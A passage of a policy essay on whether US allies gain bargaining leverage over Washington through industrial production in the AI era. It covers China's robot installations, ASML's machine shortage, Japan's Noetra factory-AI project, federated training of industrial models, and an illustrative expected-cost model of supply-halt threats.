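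Many of the world's industrial robots are in China. Brookings cites International Federation of Robotics figures showing that China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. It had about two million in operation, around 4.5 times as many as Japan. Washington would not want Chinese factories to make its weapons or the equipment that controls its power grid, so allies have an advantage in sensitive goods. For ordinary goods, an American company can often choose between suppliers in many countries, and no single ally could cut off its supplies.

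ASML is the best evidence that physical production can limit AI. The richest companies in the world want more of its machines than it can build, and the best AI models have not removed the shortage. Leicht argues similarly about research that if a new product takes 24 months to reach the market, an American company gains little from having an AI discover it a few months early. These delays protect allies only while factories are slow to build and improve. If AI and robots learn to do both quickly, a lead of a few months could grow with each round of improvement.

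There is much less evidence that allies can get access to models in exchange for industrial data. Noetra, the Japanese project to build AI for robots and factories, has attracted investment from 44 companies and organisations, so Japanese industry evidently sees value in a shared model. But no American lab is known to have guaranteed a country access in return for factory data. Brookings recommends federated training, in which each factory trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model, so the raw data never leaves the plant. But the finished model still learns from that data, so an ally that lets an American company own the model could lose its advantage anyway, as Caffarra fears. Allies would keep more leverage by owning the industrial models and buying only the general-purpose model from an American lab.

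This kind of leverage may still be growing, since companies have only begun to use AI in physical production. A contract between an American lab and a large manufacturer such as Siemens or Toyota would be a good test. The lab must need the manufacturer if it guarantees access to new models and lets the manufacturer keep its own data, whereas a discount alone would mean the manufacturer is an ordinary customer.

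### Why a large market share is not enough

An allied government's leverage depends on how much damage its refusal to supply could do and how likely Washington thinks that refusal is. A market share like ASML's 100% indicates only the potential damage. The most common mistake in this debate is to conclude from such a share alone that the government can demand almost anything.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt in supplies would cost the US $100 billion and the ally $30 billion. If American officials think there is a 5% chance that the ally would go through with it, the threat has an expected cost of $5 billion, and they would refuse any demand that cost them more. If a chip shortage doubled the damage to $200 billion, the expected cost would rise to $10 billion. If the ally instead convinced them that the chance was 25%, the expected cost would rise to $25 billion without a shortage.

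AI demand has clearly raised the first number since 2023, but almost nothing has raised the second. Japan and the Netherlands have restricted sales to China at American request, South Korea has adapted to American rules, and none of them has penalized the United States for a refusal. Their governments may have judged correctly that no dispute so far justified doing so. But an official who counts chipmaking as leverage should ask for evidence that a government would use it, such as a law that lets it delay particular exports, money set aside to compensate its companies, or an agreement with other suppliers not to replace those exports.
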